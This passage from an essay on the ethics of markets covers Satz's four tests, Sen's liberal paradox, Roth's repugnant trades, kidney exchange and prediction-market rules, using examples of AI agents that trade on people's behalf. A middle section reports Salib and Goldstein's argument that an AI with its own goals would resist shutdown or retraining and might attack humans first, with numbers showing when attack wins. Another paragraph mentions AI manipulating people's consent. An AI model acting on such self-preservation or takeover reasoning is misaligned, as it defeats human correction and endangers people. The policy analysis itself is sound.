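Some evidence suggests that prices change how people see an obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Perhaps the parents had started to think of lateness as a service they could buy. This makes the corruption objection more plausible as a claim about psychology, but it doesn't show which goods to protect. Wells (2014),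 in *Review of Michael Sandel's What money can't buy*, notes that Sandel's book relies mostly on examples, many of them from newspapers. The philosopher Debra Satz, replying to Sandel in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, agrees that markets shape our culture but thinks worries about corruption offer little guidance on where to use markets.

### Satz's four tests

Satz's own method, from *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), looks at the people in the market and at what happens to them. She asks four questions:

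- **Weak agency:** does someone lack the knowledge or control to judge a trade made by them or for them?
- **Vulnerability:** does someone need the deal so badly that the other side can set almost any terms?
- **Extreme harm to individuals:** does the market leave some of the people in it terribly badly off?
- **Extreme harm to society:** does it stop people from dealing with each other as equals?

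The medal example doesn't raise all of these objections, so a harsher one is needed too. Omar needs $5,000 for his mother's operation and tells his agent to find it by Friday. The agent meets the deadline by finding a farm whose agent will lend him the money if he lives and works there until he has repaid it. The farm credits him with $1,400 a month, charges him $1,350 for food and a bunk, and adds interest of 1% a month. The interest takes the remaining $50, so after ten years he still owes $5,000.

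| Satz's question | Dana's medal | Omar's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agency | Yes, she doesn't know about the sale | Yes, unless someone shows him the arithmetic |
| Vulnerability | No, unless she is desperate for cash | Yes, if nobody else will lend to him |
| Extreme harm to individuals | No, though she may be upset | Yes, he may never be able to leave |
| Extreme harm to society | No | Yes, if many people work on these terms |

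Satz doesn't think a bad answer automatically justifies a ban. Asking Dana first would fix the only problem with the medal. A ban on loans like Omar's would keep him off the farm, but his mother still wouldn't get her operation. Radin calls this a double bind, because letting poor people make a degrading trade can hurt them, and so can forbidding it while leaving them poor. A cheap public loan would help Omar more than a ban.

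These questions are easier to use than the corruption objection, because you can look up the interest rate and find out whether Omar had other offers. But nobody has said exactly how bad a harm must be to count as extreme. The question about society also brings back harm to people outside the deal, as Kaushik Basu's argument about whole classes of contract does. This harm is hard to price, though. For example, if half the workers in a district can't quit, they may not dare to vote against their employer's candidate for sheriff.

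### If you may give it away, may you sell it?

Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reject most of this in *Markets Without Limits* (2016). They hold that if you may do something for free, you may do it for money. They agree that nobody should sell child pornography, but argue that money isn't what makes the sale wrong, because nobody should own it or give it away either. By their principle, Dana may sell Victor the medal because she may give it to him.

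Brennan and Jaworski accept limits on how people sell things, such as rules against fraud, so they can object to part of Omar's contract. People may work on a farm for nothing, so they may also work there to pay off a loan. But the contract stops Omar from leaving, as a volunteer could, and that term would be just as objectionable if he had agreed to it as a favour.

They answer the corruption objection by arguing that the meaning of a sale is a convention. Cash is a rude wedding present in some places and a normal one in others. They think people should change a convention if it prevents a trade that would do a lot of good. This is reasonable advice to a society, but Dana can't change a convention alone. Selling the medal this year will hurt her cousins, whatever people come to think about medals later.

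Brennan and Jaworski's principle works less well when payment changes what someone will do next. Suppose a close pitch really was a strike, and the pitcher's team pays the umpire $100 for calling it correctly. He could have made the same call for free, but now he has a reason to favour that team on the next close pitch. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that the umpire has a duty to avoid such temptations. That seems right, but their principle doesn't help us work out who else has such a duty.

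Money also affects how often people do something. Hardly anyone gives a family medal to a stranger, but once agents search people's belongings for things worth $800, thousands of families might sell theirs. The fact that one gift is harmless doesn't show that thousands of sales would be.

Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, goes further than Brennan and Jaworski and proposes giving advanced AI systems a definition of morality under which "all voluntary exchanges are moral". In Carlson's view, a third party who prevents a trade that two agents want is imposing its values on them. One advantage of this definition is that a machine can apply it without settling what is good for people. But it contains no exception for harm to outsiders, so it would approve an agreement between two paint sellers to fix prices. Carlson also concedes that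 it may not protect people from an AI that understands human psychology well enough to manipulate them. A manipulated person would agree to every trade, which is the kind of situation Satz's question about weak agency is meant to identify.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) draws on the economist Steven Cheung's idea that customs and courtesies are also transactions. A child who smiles and gets some candy has made a trade, and people use prices instead of smiles when prices are easier to arrange. On this view, there is nothing outside trade for the corruption objection to protect. Chai applies the idea to the parts of a single AI system, which compete for computing power. Applied to families, it misses a difference most parents would notice between a child who smiles and one who charges a dollar per smile.

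### What trade might prevent

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AIs with goals of their own should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. They think this would make a war between humans and AIs less likely. If they are right, banning a kind of trade may do harm beyond the loss of the trade itself, by making such a war more likely.

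Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI system belongs to the company that built it. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it. The AI will want to prevent this, because either would stop it from achieving its goals. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking first, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. Promising not to attack doesn't help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue over the broken promise.

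Small contracts don't have this problem. People might give an AI some computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, and a court could enforce the bargain. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and the prospect of many more gives both a reason to keep the peace.

A ban on some trades could lead an AI to attack humans if it removes enough of the gains from peace. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI and trade is worth 12 a year. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, endless trade is worth 12 / 0.10 = 120, so it prefers peace. If humans ban a quarter of the trade, the rest is worth 90, so it prefers to attack. But if trade is worth 50 a year, the same ban leaves 375, and the AI still prefers peace. The argument therefore counts against broad bans when the gains from trade are barely enough to prevent a conflict, but it has little force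 against a ban as narrow as one on selling medals.

Salib and Goldstein don't oppose all limits. They point out that an AI with property has something to lose, so the law could punish it for violence or fraud. They also discuss the danger that AIs would use their contracts to gain power, but expect the rights to do more good than harm. Their argument doesn't directly apply to Dana's agent, which has nothing of its own to fight for.

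### Rules that can make everyone worse off

Kaplow and Shavell (2001) make a more general argument in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. They prove that any policy rule that gives weight to something other than people's welfare will sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everyone.

Suppose a regulator adds up everybody's gains in dollars and subtracts $50 for each honour sold. Dana and Victor are the only people, and the sale of a medal is worth $30 to Dana and $10 to Victor. The total is −$10, so the regulator blocks a sale that everyone wants. A penalty of $1 would also block a sale that gained each of them 40 cents.

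The proof works for any such rule. Let F be the score the rule gives to an outcome. If F depends on something besides welfare, there must be two outcomes, A and B, that leave every person equally well off but get different scores, say F(A) > F(B). Now give each person in B a small sum of money, ε, and call the result B′. Everyone prefers B′ to A. Kaplow and Shavell assume that F is continuous in at least one good, such as money, so a small enough change in that good makes only a small change in the score. Then, for a small enough ε, F(A) > F(B′), so the rule ranks A above B′ even though everyone would be better off in B′.

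The law professor Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that a sensible theory of fairness would put the Pareto principle first, so that any outcome everyone prefers is chosen. Fairness then matters only when people disagree, and in those cases it always protects somebody who wants the protection. This avoids the result by giving up continuity. If the sale leaves everybody a cent better off, Chang's rule allows it, but if one person instead ends up a cent worse off, considerations of fairness apply in full and may block it.

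How serious that is depends on why one wants continuity. Woo (2018) calls the continuity assumption problematic and proves the theorem again from a weaker assumption, which rules out magnifying small errors. Chang's rule seems to magnify them, and agents make errors. An agent that mistakes Dana's one-cent loss for a one-cent gain would be wrong about whether fairness applies at all.

Chang and two co-authors later objected that welfarism, as theorists define it, also requires every society to use the same scoring rule, and that proving this takes stronger assumptions. In a reply under the same title, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but answer that familiar principles of fairness already depend on factors other than welfare within a single society.

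The theorem rarely applies to actual bans, because it concerns outcomes that are worse for everyone, and in a country of millions somebody will nearly always prefer the ban. As Chang points out, Kaplow and Shavell also count all preferences as part of welfare, including preferences about what strangers do. Anyone who relies on Kaplow and Shavell to defend free exchange therefore has to accept that enough disgust could justify a ban, as it did with dwarf-tossing on Roth's reading of that case.

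### Sen's liberal paradox

The usual defence of voluntary trade appeals to both liberty and mutual benefit. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that these can conflict. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
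|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude hates the book but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

Now suppose that a society lets each person decide what he himself reads, and also follows the Pareto principle:

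1. "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because that is up to Lewd, and he wants to read.
2. "Nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", because that is up to Prude, and he doesn't.
3. "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it", because both of them prefer it.

The ranking is circular, so every option loses to another. Whatever the society picks, it either overrules someone about his own reading or rejects an outcome that both men prefer. Sen proved that no rule that works for all possible preferences can always follow unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over even one personal choice each.

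Prude and Lewd could escape with a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights in this way. Chang defends the proposal and cites others who think Sen misunderstood liberalism. Russell Hardin counts the right to make contracts among the most important liberal rights. Brian Barry says a liberal protects people's private sphere from unwanted interference, not from their own wish to trade it.

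One of Sen's objections to Gibbard's solution was that it gives up personal liberty every time liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle, which Sen found hard to justify. Chang answers that it does so only when the person whose liberty is at stake cares more about meddling than about that liberty.

Sen also doubted that Lewd could enforce the contract. Once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude can get his favourite outcome by not reading it. Chang considers this a practical difficulty, which doesn't show that the trade would be bad if it could happen. A state can also decline to enforce such contracts without banning them. Basu's *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) reports that Indian courts hold invalid agreements in which workers give up legal protection against dismissal in return for high pay, so people rarely sign them.

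Sen's most interesting objection is that Prude and Lewd might not want the contract. A person can wish his neighbour read something else and still think it is none of his business. Sen later accepted that people should generally be free to trade rights like these, so the remaining dispute is mostly about whether they would or should want to. Chang replies that if either man refuses on principle, they don't both prefer the trade all things considered, and the paradox disappears.

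Agents would change both of these last points. An e-reader could report each page that Prude turns, and Lewd's agent could hold a deposit until he finishes, so the men could enforce the contract without a court. But monitoring Prude's reading would further reduce his privacy. And if each man gives his agent only the ranking in the table, the agents will find the contract immediately, because it is the only deal both men prefer to letting Lewd read. The ranking doesn't include the thought that what the other man reads is none of their business. A person might act on that thought without putting it into words, but an agent that asked only about outcomes would never learn of it.

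### When no human handles the exchange

Delegating a trade to an agent might seem to weaken the corruption objection. If Dana's agent negotiates the sale of her grandfather's medal, she never haggles over it, and nobody has to name a price aloud. If the wrong lay in viewing something that deserves reverence as a buyer would, perhaps software couldn't commit it, because software has no reverence to lose.

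Trades between agents still affect the people they represent. If Dana's agent sells her medal for $800, she will have the money instead of the medal, and her cousins will hear about it. If thousands of agents sell medals, people will know what a medal is worth in dollars, even though agents negotiated the sales.

Delegating to an agent makes some exchanges worse. Suppose Dana's party keeps Ruth awake. Ruth's agent complains, Dana's agent offers $30 and a well-written apology, and Ruth's agent accepts both. Dana hasn't apologised, and Ruth hasn't forgiven her. Removing the $30 wouldn't help, because a free apology from Dana's agent would be just as empty. The apology had to come from Dana, and nobody asked her for it. Brennan and Jaworski could agree, since the agent couldn't have apologised in her place for free either.

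Favours are a harder case. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagine two assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation, and one pays the other to give way. Between strangers this looks like an improvement, because the room goes to whoever wants it more and the other gets something for losing it. But suppose two friends share a holiday house, and one friend's agent pays the other's $12 for the better bedroom. The payment replaces a favour that one friend would have owed the other, and small debts of this kind are part of how people stay friends.

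Agents don't have to charge for everything, and Krier's agents let the neighbour in labour drive past for free. But a lot depends on what people tell their agents. In the Project Deal interviews, people were asked to name prices, which makes sense for a folding bike. If an agent did this for everything in the house, and then for evenings and favours, its owner would have to start thinking of them all as having a price. Harvard's *Legal Theory* quotes Radin's summary of the strongest case against commodification, which is that constant buying and selling turns a person into a "profit- and preference-maximizer". Arrow objected that nobody has clearly shown how such talk affects behaviour. The worry also applies much less to an agent that learns from what its owner does and rarely asks for a price.

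### Does delegation strengthen consent?

An agent can make consent better informed. Omar was in a hurry and might never have worked out that his debt would stay at $5,000. A competent agent can calculate that instantly and ask two hundred other lenders before Friday. So a good agent reduces weak agency and vulnerability, and some trades that looked bad when desperate people made them alone might become acceptable.

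This depends on the agent having the right instructions and being as good as the other side's agent. Omar's agent had all the figures on the debt, but its task was to find $5,000. And as in Project Deal, a user may not notice that the other side has the better agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often can't oversee them as they happen. At that speed, a person agrees only to a general instruction, not to any particular trade.

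Chang objects to paternalism because he thinks a liberal should respect people's own choices, including a choice to trade away a right. He distinguishes "manifest" preferences, which people reveal by choosing, from "true" preferences, which they would have if they made no mistakes. A state that blocks a trade to serve somebody's true preferences overrides a choice that person has made. But when Dana's agent sells the medal, Dana hasn't revealed any preference about it. The agent guessed from an instruction about things she no longer needs. A rule that stops the sale until she has seen the offer doesn't override her, and she can still sell the medal if she wants to.

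Forbidding an agent to make a trade requires a weaker reason than forbidding the trade itself. The law already treats some human representatives this way. Someone with a power of attorney can usually sell the principal's house, but generally can't marry for her or make her will, although she can do both herself. Arrow's doubt about officials who decide what is too personal to sell has much less force here, because Dana would make that decision.

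Such a rule wouldn't help Omar much. If his agent showed him the loan and the arithmetic, he might well agree, because his mother needs the operation. Anyone who would still forbid the contract has to base the objection on what it would do to him, or to a country where such contracts were common. They also have to explain how else he would get the $5,000.

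## How societies come to ban a trade, and how the line moves

A medieval priest would have objected to the interest on Omar's loan. A tobacco planter in colonial Virginia would have seen nothing odd in making Omar work on the farm until he had paid it off. Most people today react the other way round. They pay interest on a mortgage without a second thought, but they would be shocked by a contract that kept someone on a farm until he cleared a debt. Roth uses the same pair of examples in his 2026 book *Moral Economics* to show that repugnance changes over time and from place to place, according to Stanford University's *What happens when markets collide with morality?*

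### Interest and indentured servitude

The medieval Church condemned charging any interest on a loan. This makes more sense if you picture the borrower as a farmer whose harvest has failed. He borrows ten sacks of grain to feed his family and has to return twelve, so the lender profits from his hunger. But as trade grew, more borrowers were merchants. A merchant who borrows £100, turns it into £130 by shipping wool and repays £110 keeps a £20 profit. Interest probably became respectable partly because the typical borrower changed, although the contract stayed the same.

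English law on interest moved back and forth. Parliament allowed interest of up to 10% in 1545, banned it again in 1552, and brought the 10% limit back in 1571. It had lowered the limit to 5% by 1714 and abolished the limit in 1854. Roth sees modern expressions of the old repugnance in American state laws against usury and in Islamic banks, since most interpreters of Islamic law still forbid interest.

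Indentured servitude, now banned, was once a common way for Europeans to pay for passage across the Atlantic. A migrant signed a contract to work for several years, and the ship's captain sold the contract to an employer on arrival. Both sides were often willing, at least when they signed.

Courts came to doubt that signing an indenture was enough to make the service voluntary. In 1821 Mary Clark, a Black woman in Indiana, asked the state's Supreme Court to release her from an indenture she had signed. The court reasoned that her service became involuntary once she wanted to leave, even though she had agreed to it earlier. The Thirteenth Amendment outlawed involuntary servitude across the United States in 1865, and courts have read it to cover indentures.

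By then few Europeans still travelled to the United States this way. The economist David Galenson attributes the decline largely to fares falling relative to incomes, which let migrants pay their own way. People condemn a trade more easily once hardly anybody needs it, so some of what looks like moral progress may result from changes in prices.

The two changes also affected each other. In colonial America, courts could imprison debtors who couldn't pay or sentence them to indentured servitude. Roth notes that legislators made bankruptcy law less harsh as debt became more acceptable and servitude less so.

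### Life insurance and the right to hold a policy

Many people in the early 1800s found life insurance repugnant because it put a price on a life and paid out when the person died. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer describes how American insurers struggled to sell policies until the 1840s. They eventually persuaded customers, and many of the clergy, that a good father's duty to his family included insuring his life.

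A practical objection was also that someone who holds a policy on a stranger's life gains if the stranger dies soon. In eighteenth-century London, people gambled by buying policies on the lives of public figures. Parliament responded in 1774 by requiring an insurable interest, meaning that the buyer must stand to lose something if the insured person dies. Under such a rule, a woman can insure her husband's life but not her neighbour's.

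In a 1911 US Supreme Court case, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a life insurance policy gives a holder with no stake in the insured person's survival "a sinister counter interest" in that person's death. But the case also shows how hard the principle is to apply consistently. A man who needed money for an operation had sold his policy to a doctor for $100, and Holmes's court upheld the sale. So a stranger could not take out a policy on the man's life, but could buy one that he already had.

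Investment funds now buy life insurance policies from elderly and terminally ill people who want the cash while they are alive. Insurance companies lobby against this, and their allies call it repugnant for a fund to profit from deaths. Roth points out that companies selling annuities, which pay a yearly income for life, also profit when customers die early. He suspects insurers may use other people's repugnance to protect their business.

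The rule on insurable interest banned the most frightening case and left the useful ones legal. It is hard to say how much the rule helped acceptance, because the sales campaign and the growth of cities also contributed.

### IVF: an objection that events answered and one they did not

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the embryo in a womb. Before any baby had been born through IVF, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, told Congress that if it went ahead "all hell will break loose". Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in 1978, and her sister Natalie became the fortieth four years later. By 2010, when Robert Edwards won a Nobel prize for developing IVF, millions of people had been born through assisted reproduction.

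Roth told Thought Economics that the Vatican's spokesman on bioethics called the prize "completely out of order" because clinics usually create more embryos than they transfer, and the rest end up abandoned or dead.

Roth distinguishes opposition that depends on consequences from opposition that doesn't. Watson predicted that IVF would cause an upheaval, but people saw healthy children born instead. The Vatican's objection didn't depend on the children's health. If an embryo has the moral status of a person, every successful clinic makes matters worse. This suggests we can guess which objections to a new trade will fade by asking the objectors what they expect to happen and whether they would change their minds if it didn't.

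### Bans that rest on little besides repugnance

The Californian ban on horse meat does not rest on any such prediction. The law allows people to kill horses unless they know or should know that someone will eat the meat. In 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 351 to 40 to stop the slaughter of horses for human food nationwide, though Roth doubted that the bill would become law.

The French ban on dwarf-tossing is similar. Regulators could have protected the performer by requiring a helmet and kneepads. Instead, the interior ministry called in 1991 for a ban on human rights grounds, and some towns imposed one. The performer got the bans overturned in court, but France's highest administrative court restored them in 1995. He then took his case to the United Nations.

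Most people who support bans like these lose little by them. A Californian who would never order horse meat gives up nothing by voting against it. The loss falls on a small group, such as immigrants from places where people eat horse, or one man who makes his living by being thrown. A large vote for a ban is therefore weak evidence that the trade does much harm, though the majority may still be right.

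A law can also sustain the public feeling that supports it. In the 1820s, British law allowed anatomists to dissect only the bodies of executed murderers, and grave robbers supplied the other bodies they used. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, complained in 1824 that this policy sustained the public's prejudice against dissection, presumably because it made dissection look like part of the punishment. Parliament widened the legal supply in 1832. Public attitudes have since changed, and people now queue at museums to see partly dissected bodies in artistic poses.

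### Why money can turn a good act into a forbidden one

The horse meat law forbids restaurants from selling the meat but doesn't forbid families from cooking it. Roth explains that its supporters disliked people eating horses, whether at home or in restaurants, but restaurants are easier to regulate than kitchens. Laws like this target sales because sales are easier to see than private use.

In other cases people object to the payment itself. People admire a woman who gives her brother a kidney, but many would object if she sold it to him. After Iran released a group of captured British sailors in 2007, their superiors let them sell their stories to the press. Two did so before public outrage led to a ban on payment for the others. When Roth wrote that year, a woman in Massachusetts or California could sell her eggs to a couple who wanted a child but could only donate them to researchers.

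In the Thought Economics interview, Roth explains this by saying that money lets us deal with strangers, so it feels out of place between people who are close. Parents spend a lot raising a child, but would offend the child by presenting a bill at eighteen. His explanation fits the brother's kidney better than the eggs, since neither the couple nor the researchers are the woman's family.

His 2007 paper sorts objections to paying organ donors into three classes. One, a form of the corruption objection, is that a price turns part of a person into an object. Pope John Paul II praised organ donation but condemned treating organs as items of trade. Rabbis, however, have been moving towards the view that a living kidney donor may accept compensation in some circumstances, because Jewish law puts such weight on saving a life.

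Another objection is that a large payment might coerce poor people. When a group of transplant specialists proposed giving kidney donors a package of benefits that included $5,000 for pain and suffering, a critic replied that the $5,000 could be several months' pay for someone on the minimum wage. The US National Bioethics Advisory Commission applied similar reasoning to medical experiments and suggested that ethics boards might ask researchers to pay less if the participants were poor. The strange result is that the people who need the money most get the least for the same risk.

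Ambuehl, Niederle and Roth (2015) tested whether ordinary people find high payments ethically troubling. They asked people online to judge medical trials that paid participants different amounts. A substantial minority did find high payments troubling. These people expected more participants to regret taking part when the pay was high, and thought more of them would have been better off without the offer. The researchers' explanation is that observers partly put themselves in the participant's place. If you would never join a trial for $50, and suspect that someone who joins for $10,000 is making a mistake, the larger sum seems to tempt people into a bad decision.

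Pressure can also arise when donors are not paid. A daughter may find it harder to refuse her father a kidney than to turn down $5,000 for one. Iran allows payment to kidney donors, and according to one account of its system, the supply of paid strangers has reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate for nothing.

The remaining worry is that a legal price for kidneys could lead to uses beyond the sale itself. The farm that lent Omar $5,000 could ask for a kidney as collateral, and a welfare office could count his spare kidney among his assets. He would then be worse off than before, even if he never wanted to sell. Defenders of payment reply that a law could forbid those uses while allowing the sale, but it is hard to promise in advance what legislators will do later.

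### Taking the money out: kidney exchange

Suppose Paul has type B blood and needs a kidney. His wife Anna wants to give him one of hers, but she is type A, so his body would probably reject it. Tom, a patient in another city, also needs a kidney and is type A, and his sister Beth, who would donate to him, is type B. Until about 2000, the hospitals would usually have sent Anna and Beth home. In a kidney exchange, Anna gives a kidney to Tom and Beth gives one to Paul. Roth and his colleagues designed systems that find such matches among many pairs. Someone who donates to a stranger can also start a chain, in which each patient's relative or friend donates to the next patient, and some chains have led to tens of transplants.

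This was legally awkward, because a US law of 1984 forbids transferring an organ for transplant in return for "valuable consideration". Anna gets no cash, but she gives up a kidney on the condition that her husband receives one, and that is worth a great deal to her. In December 2007 Congress voted unanimously to amend the law to make clear that it permits kidney exchange. Kidney exchange now accounts for around 30% of American kidney transplants from living donors, according to Thought Economics.

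The worry about coercion better explains why the objections disappeared with the money. Anna takes part because her husband is ill, and being poor gives her no extra reason to do so. A rich patient also can't use cash to get ahead of Paul. A dislike of treating organs as goods can't fully explain the change, because kidney exchange treats Anna's kidney and Beth's as interchangeable, just as a market would.

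In 1999, surgeons in Switzerland carried out Europe's first kidney exchange, between a German pair and a Swiss pair. German news media denounced the German surgeon involved as an organ trafficker. Roth told Thought Economics in 2026 that Germany and Brazil still allow living donation only within a family. The rule is meant to prevent secret payments, but it also prevents nearly all exchanges.

Objections returned when money entered the exchanges indirectly. Roth promotes exchanges between rich and poorer countries. An American patient who can't find a compatible donor swaps with, say, a Filipino patient who has a donor but can't afford the operation, and the American side pays for both transplants. It can afford both because a transplant costs about as much as one year of dialysis, and dialysis has to continue year after year. A physician who directed transplant policy at the World Health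 Organization argued that one such exchange had exploited the Filipino patient. Roth replied that the patient would have died without it.

Removing money from a trade doesn't always make it acceptable, either. Roth's team also helped Boston assign children to public schools. A child got priority at a school that an older sibling already attended. Sometimes two children each preferred the school where the other had priority, and one of the team's designs would have let them swap priorities. No money would have changed hands and both families would have gained, but Boston rejected the design. Officials felt that the priority was meant to keep siblings together and that families shouldn't trade it.

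### Betting on violence

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 30 cents, traders as a group think the event has roughly a 30% chance. In 2003 the US government planned to fund such a market on events related to terrorism, hoping to collect scattered information. It cancelled the plan in July amid a public outcry. Tom Daschle, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said he couldn't believe that anyone would seriously propose "that we trade in death". Some critics also worried that terrorists could place bets. Prediction markets on other subjects continued.

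Congress later gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, the power to block contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, according to the law firm Cahill, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute. In 2023 the CFTC blocked an exchange called Kalshi from offering contracts on US elections. Kalshi won in court, and the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of president, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) recounts.

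Trading grew quickly in the meantime. Volume on registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The CFTC proposed this rule in June, after withdrawing a stricter 2024 proposal in February, and approved the final version on 4 December.

The new rule applies to a contract only if its payout depends directly on one of the five activities. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, contrasts this with covering any contract that merely touches on a sensitive topic. The June proposal illustrated the test with examples, several of them about the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro:

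| The contract pays if | Does it fall under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Russia strikes Kyiv with a missile or drone during a given quarter | Yes, as war |
| The price of crude oil closes above $120 a barrel | No, even though war affects the price |
| An organised faction kills Maduro | Yes, as assassination |
| Maduro is out of office by a given date | Yes, because assassination is one way for that to happen |
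| Maduro leaves office by losing an election, resigning or dying naturally | No |
| A particular person commits a murder | Yes, as unlawful activity |
| A court convicts a particular person of fraud | No, because a conviction is a lawful act |

Contracts that fall under the rule are no longer banned automatically. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC will weigh a contract's usefulness against its risks, and that it expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that pay out directly on terrorism, assassination or war. The review lasts 90 days unless the exchange agrees to an extension. If the CFTC issues no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the market.

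The agency's reasons go well beyond Daschle's. Someone who holds a contract on an attack might carry out the attack to collect. If each contract costs two cents and pays $1, a person planning an attack could buy 100,000 of them for $2,000 and collect $100,000. Holmes described this incentive in the insurance case. Attackers could also bet against the attack to make it look unlikely, hoping that guards would look elsewhere. People with secret information would have a reason to trade on it. In April the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts related to Maduro. He allegedly traded on an unregistered platform, which the new rule would not reach.

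But someone who knows that a war is about to start can also buy oil, which the rule doesn't restrict, and could make far more money there. Oil is different because other people need the market. An airline that buys oil futures protects itself against a rise in the price of fuel, so it has something like an insurable interest. Few people could use a contract on a politician's murder that way. The June proposal also describes profiting from a possible assassination as against the public interest in itself, an argument not very different from what Daschle said in 2003.

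Bets on elections, economic data and sport now trade on federally regulated exchanges, though sport remains in dispute. In October the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed rules to confirm its view that states have no authority over these markets (Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). In November the attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia asked it to withdraw a proposal that treats event contracts as swaps, which are financial contracts under federal control (Tupikova (2026), in *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule*). States and the National Football League are among those urging the Supreme Court to take up the question, according to ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* (2026).

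Sports contracts reached about $6 billion in December 2025, Gayed reports. On 3 December 2026 the CFTC proposed limits on how exchanges sell to the public, including restrictions on "risk-free" bonuses, undisclosed payments to influencers and funding by credit card. Roth expects the growing variety of sports bets to increase addiction, according to Stanford University. If he is right, the most harmful of these contracts may be ones that hardly anyone found repugnant.

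### What changes people's minds

Economists often assume that people will drop an objection to a trade once they understand its benefits. Julio Elias, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis tested this for payments to organ donors in an experiment with more than 3,000 Americans, published in 2015. A little over half of those given no information beforehand supported paying donors, compared with about seven in ten of those who first read about the organ shortage and how payment might reduce it. That is a large effect for a short text, but people answered soon after reading it, and some of the effect may have worn off later.

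In another experiment that year, with 5,324 Americans, the same researchers gave some participants general information about the benefits of markets, which had no effect on their views about organ payments or prostitution. People seem willing to accept a controversial market when they see it as the solution to a particular problem, rather than when they learn that markets are efficient in general.

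In 2019 Elias, Lacetera and Macis asked 2,666 Americans to judge systems for paying kidney donors, and varied how many extra transplants each would produce. Many people supported or opposed payment whatever the number. About 18% would switch from opposing it to supporting it if the increase was large enough. Respondents especially disliked systems in which patients paid donors directly, because they considered such systems unfair. If a public agency pays donors and allocates the kidneys by medical need, rich patients can't buy a place ahead of poor ones.

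Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig also used their survey to look for what repugnant trades have in common, and found five factors: moral outrage, a perceived need for regulation, the sense that money can't measure what someone is selling, exploitation, and unknown risks. The first two are nearly synonyms for repugnance, so they don't explain much. The last three are more useful because a designer can do something about them. For example, a rule about who pays may reduce exploitation, and a small trial may reveal the risks. But a survey of this kind can't show that changing one of these features would change how people judge a trade.

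Thinking more about a trade can strengthen people's opposition to it as well as weaken it. When transplant specialists discussed Roth's paper, one participant observed that almost everyone starts with the same revulsion at organ sales, but that after thinking about it, some people come to support a market and others find deeper reasons to oppose one.

### Trades that nobody has made before

Suppose Dana has an appointment with a skin specialist on Tuesday, and Ruth has one six weeks later. Ruth has a rash that worries her, while Dana only wants a routine check. Their agents could agree to swap the appointments, with Ruth paying Dana $40. Patients rarely do this now because they don't know who else is waiting, but agents could find such a deal in seconds.

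The evidence above suggests that many people would dislike the $40 payment because it lets money decide who sees a doctor first, and that they would dislike it more if the sellers were mostly poor. A plain swap of dates would probably offend fewer people, especially if everyone knew that long waits were a problem and that swaps made them easier to bear. Judging by the school priorities in Boston, though, people might reject even a free swap if the clinic had given Dana the early date because her doctor suspected cancer, since that reason doesn't apply to Ruth.

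Agents would also make it easier to trade without money. With money, a buyer doesn't need to own anything the seller wants. Software that searches thousands of people's possessions and plans can often find a chain of swaps instead, as it does in kidney exchanges. Laws that forbid only payment would then stop fewer trades, and would miss some that people oppose mainly for reasons other than payment.

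It is much harder to predict whether a society would ban the exchange of appointments. Roth warns that people often judge similar trades differently, and his examples are trades controversial enough for someone to write about. Nobody keeps a list of the trades that could have caused an outcry but didn't. A line can also move in the wrong direction. We think abolishing indentured servitude was progress because of what it did to servants, and we would need the same kind of argument about patients to call a ban on exchanging appointments progress.

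Whether a trade is banned may depend as much on timing as on the nature of the trade. The terrorism market had no customers to defend it when the government cancelled it in 2003, but Americans had already traded billions of dollars' worth of event contracts by the time the CFTC settled on its new rule. English law took three centuries to get from its first legal limit on interest to no limit at all, but agents could exchange a million appointments before a newspaper noticed. By then, many patients would rely on the exchange.

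## What bans do once they are in place

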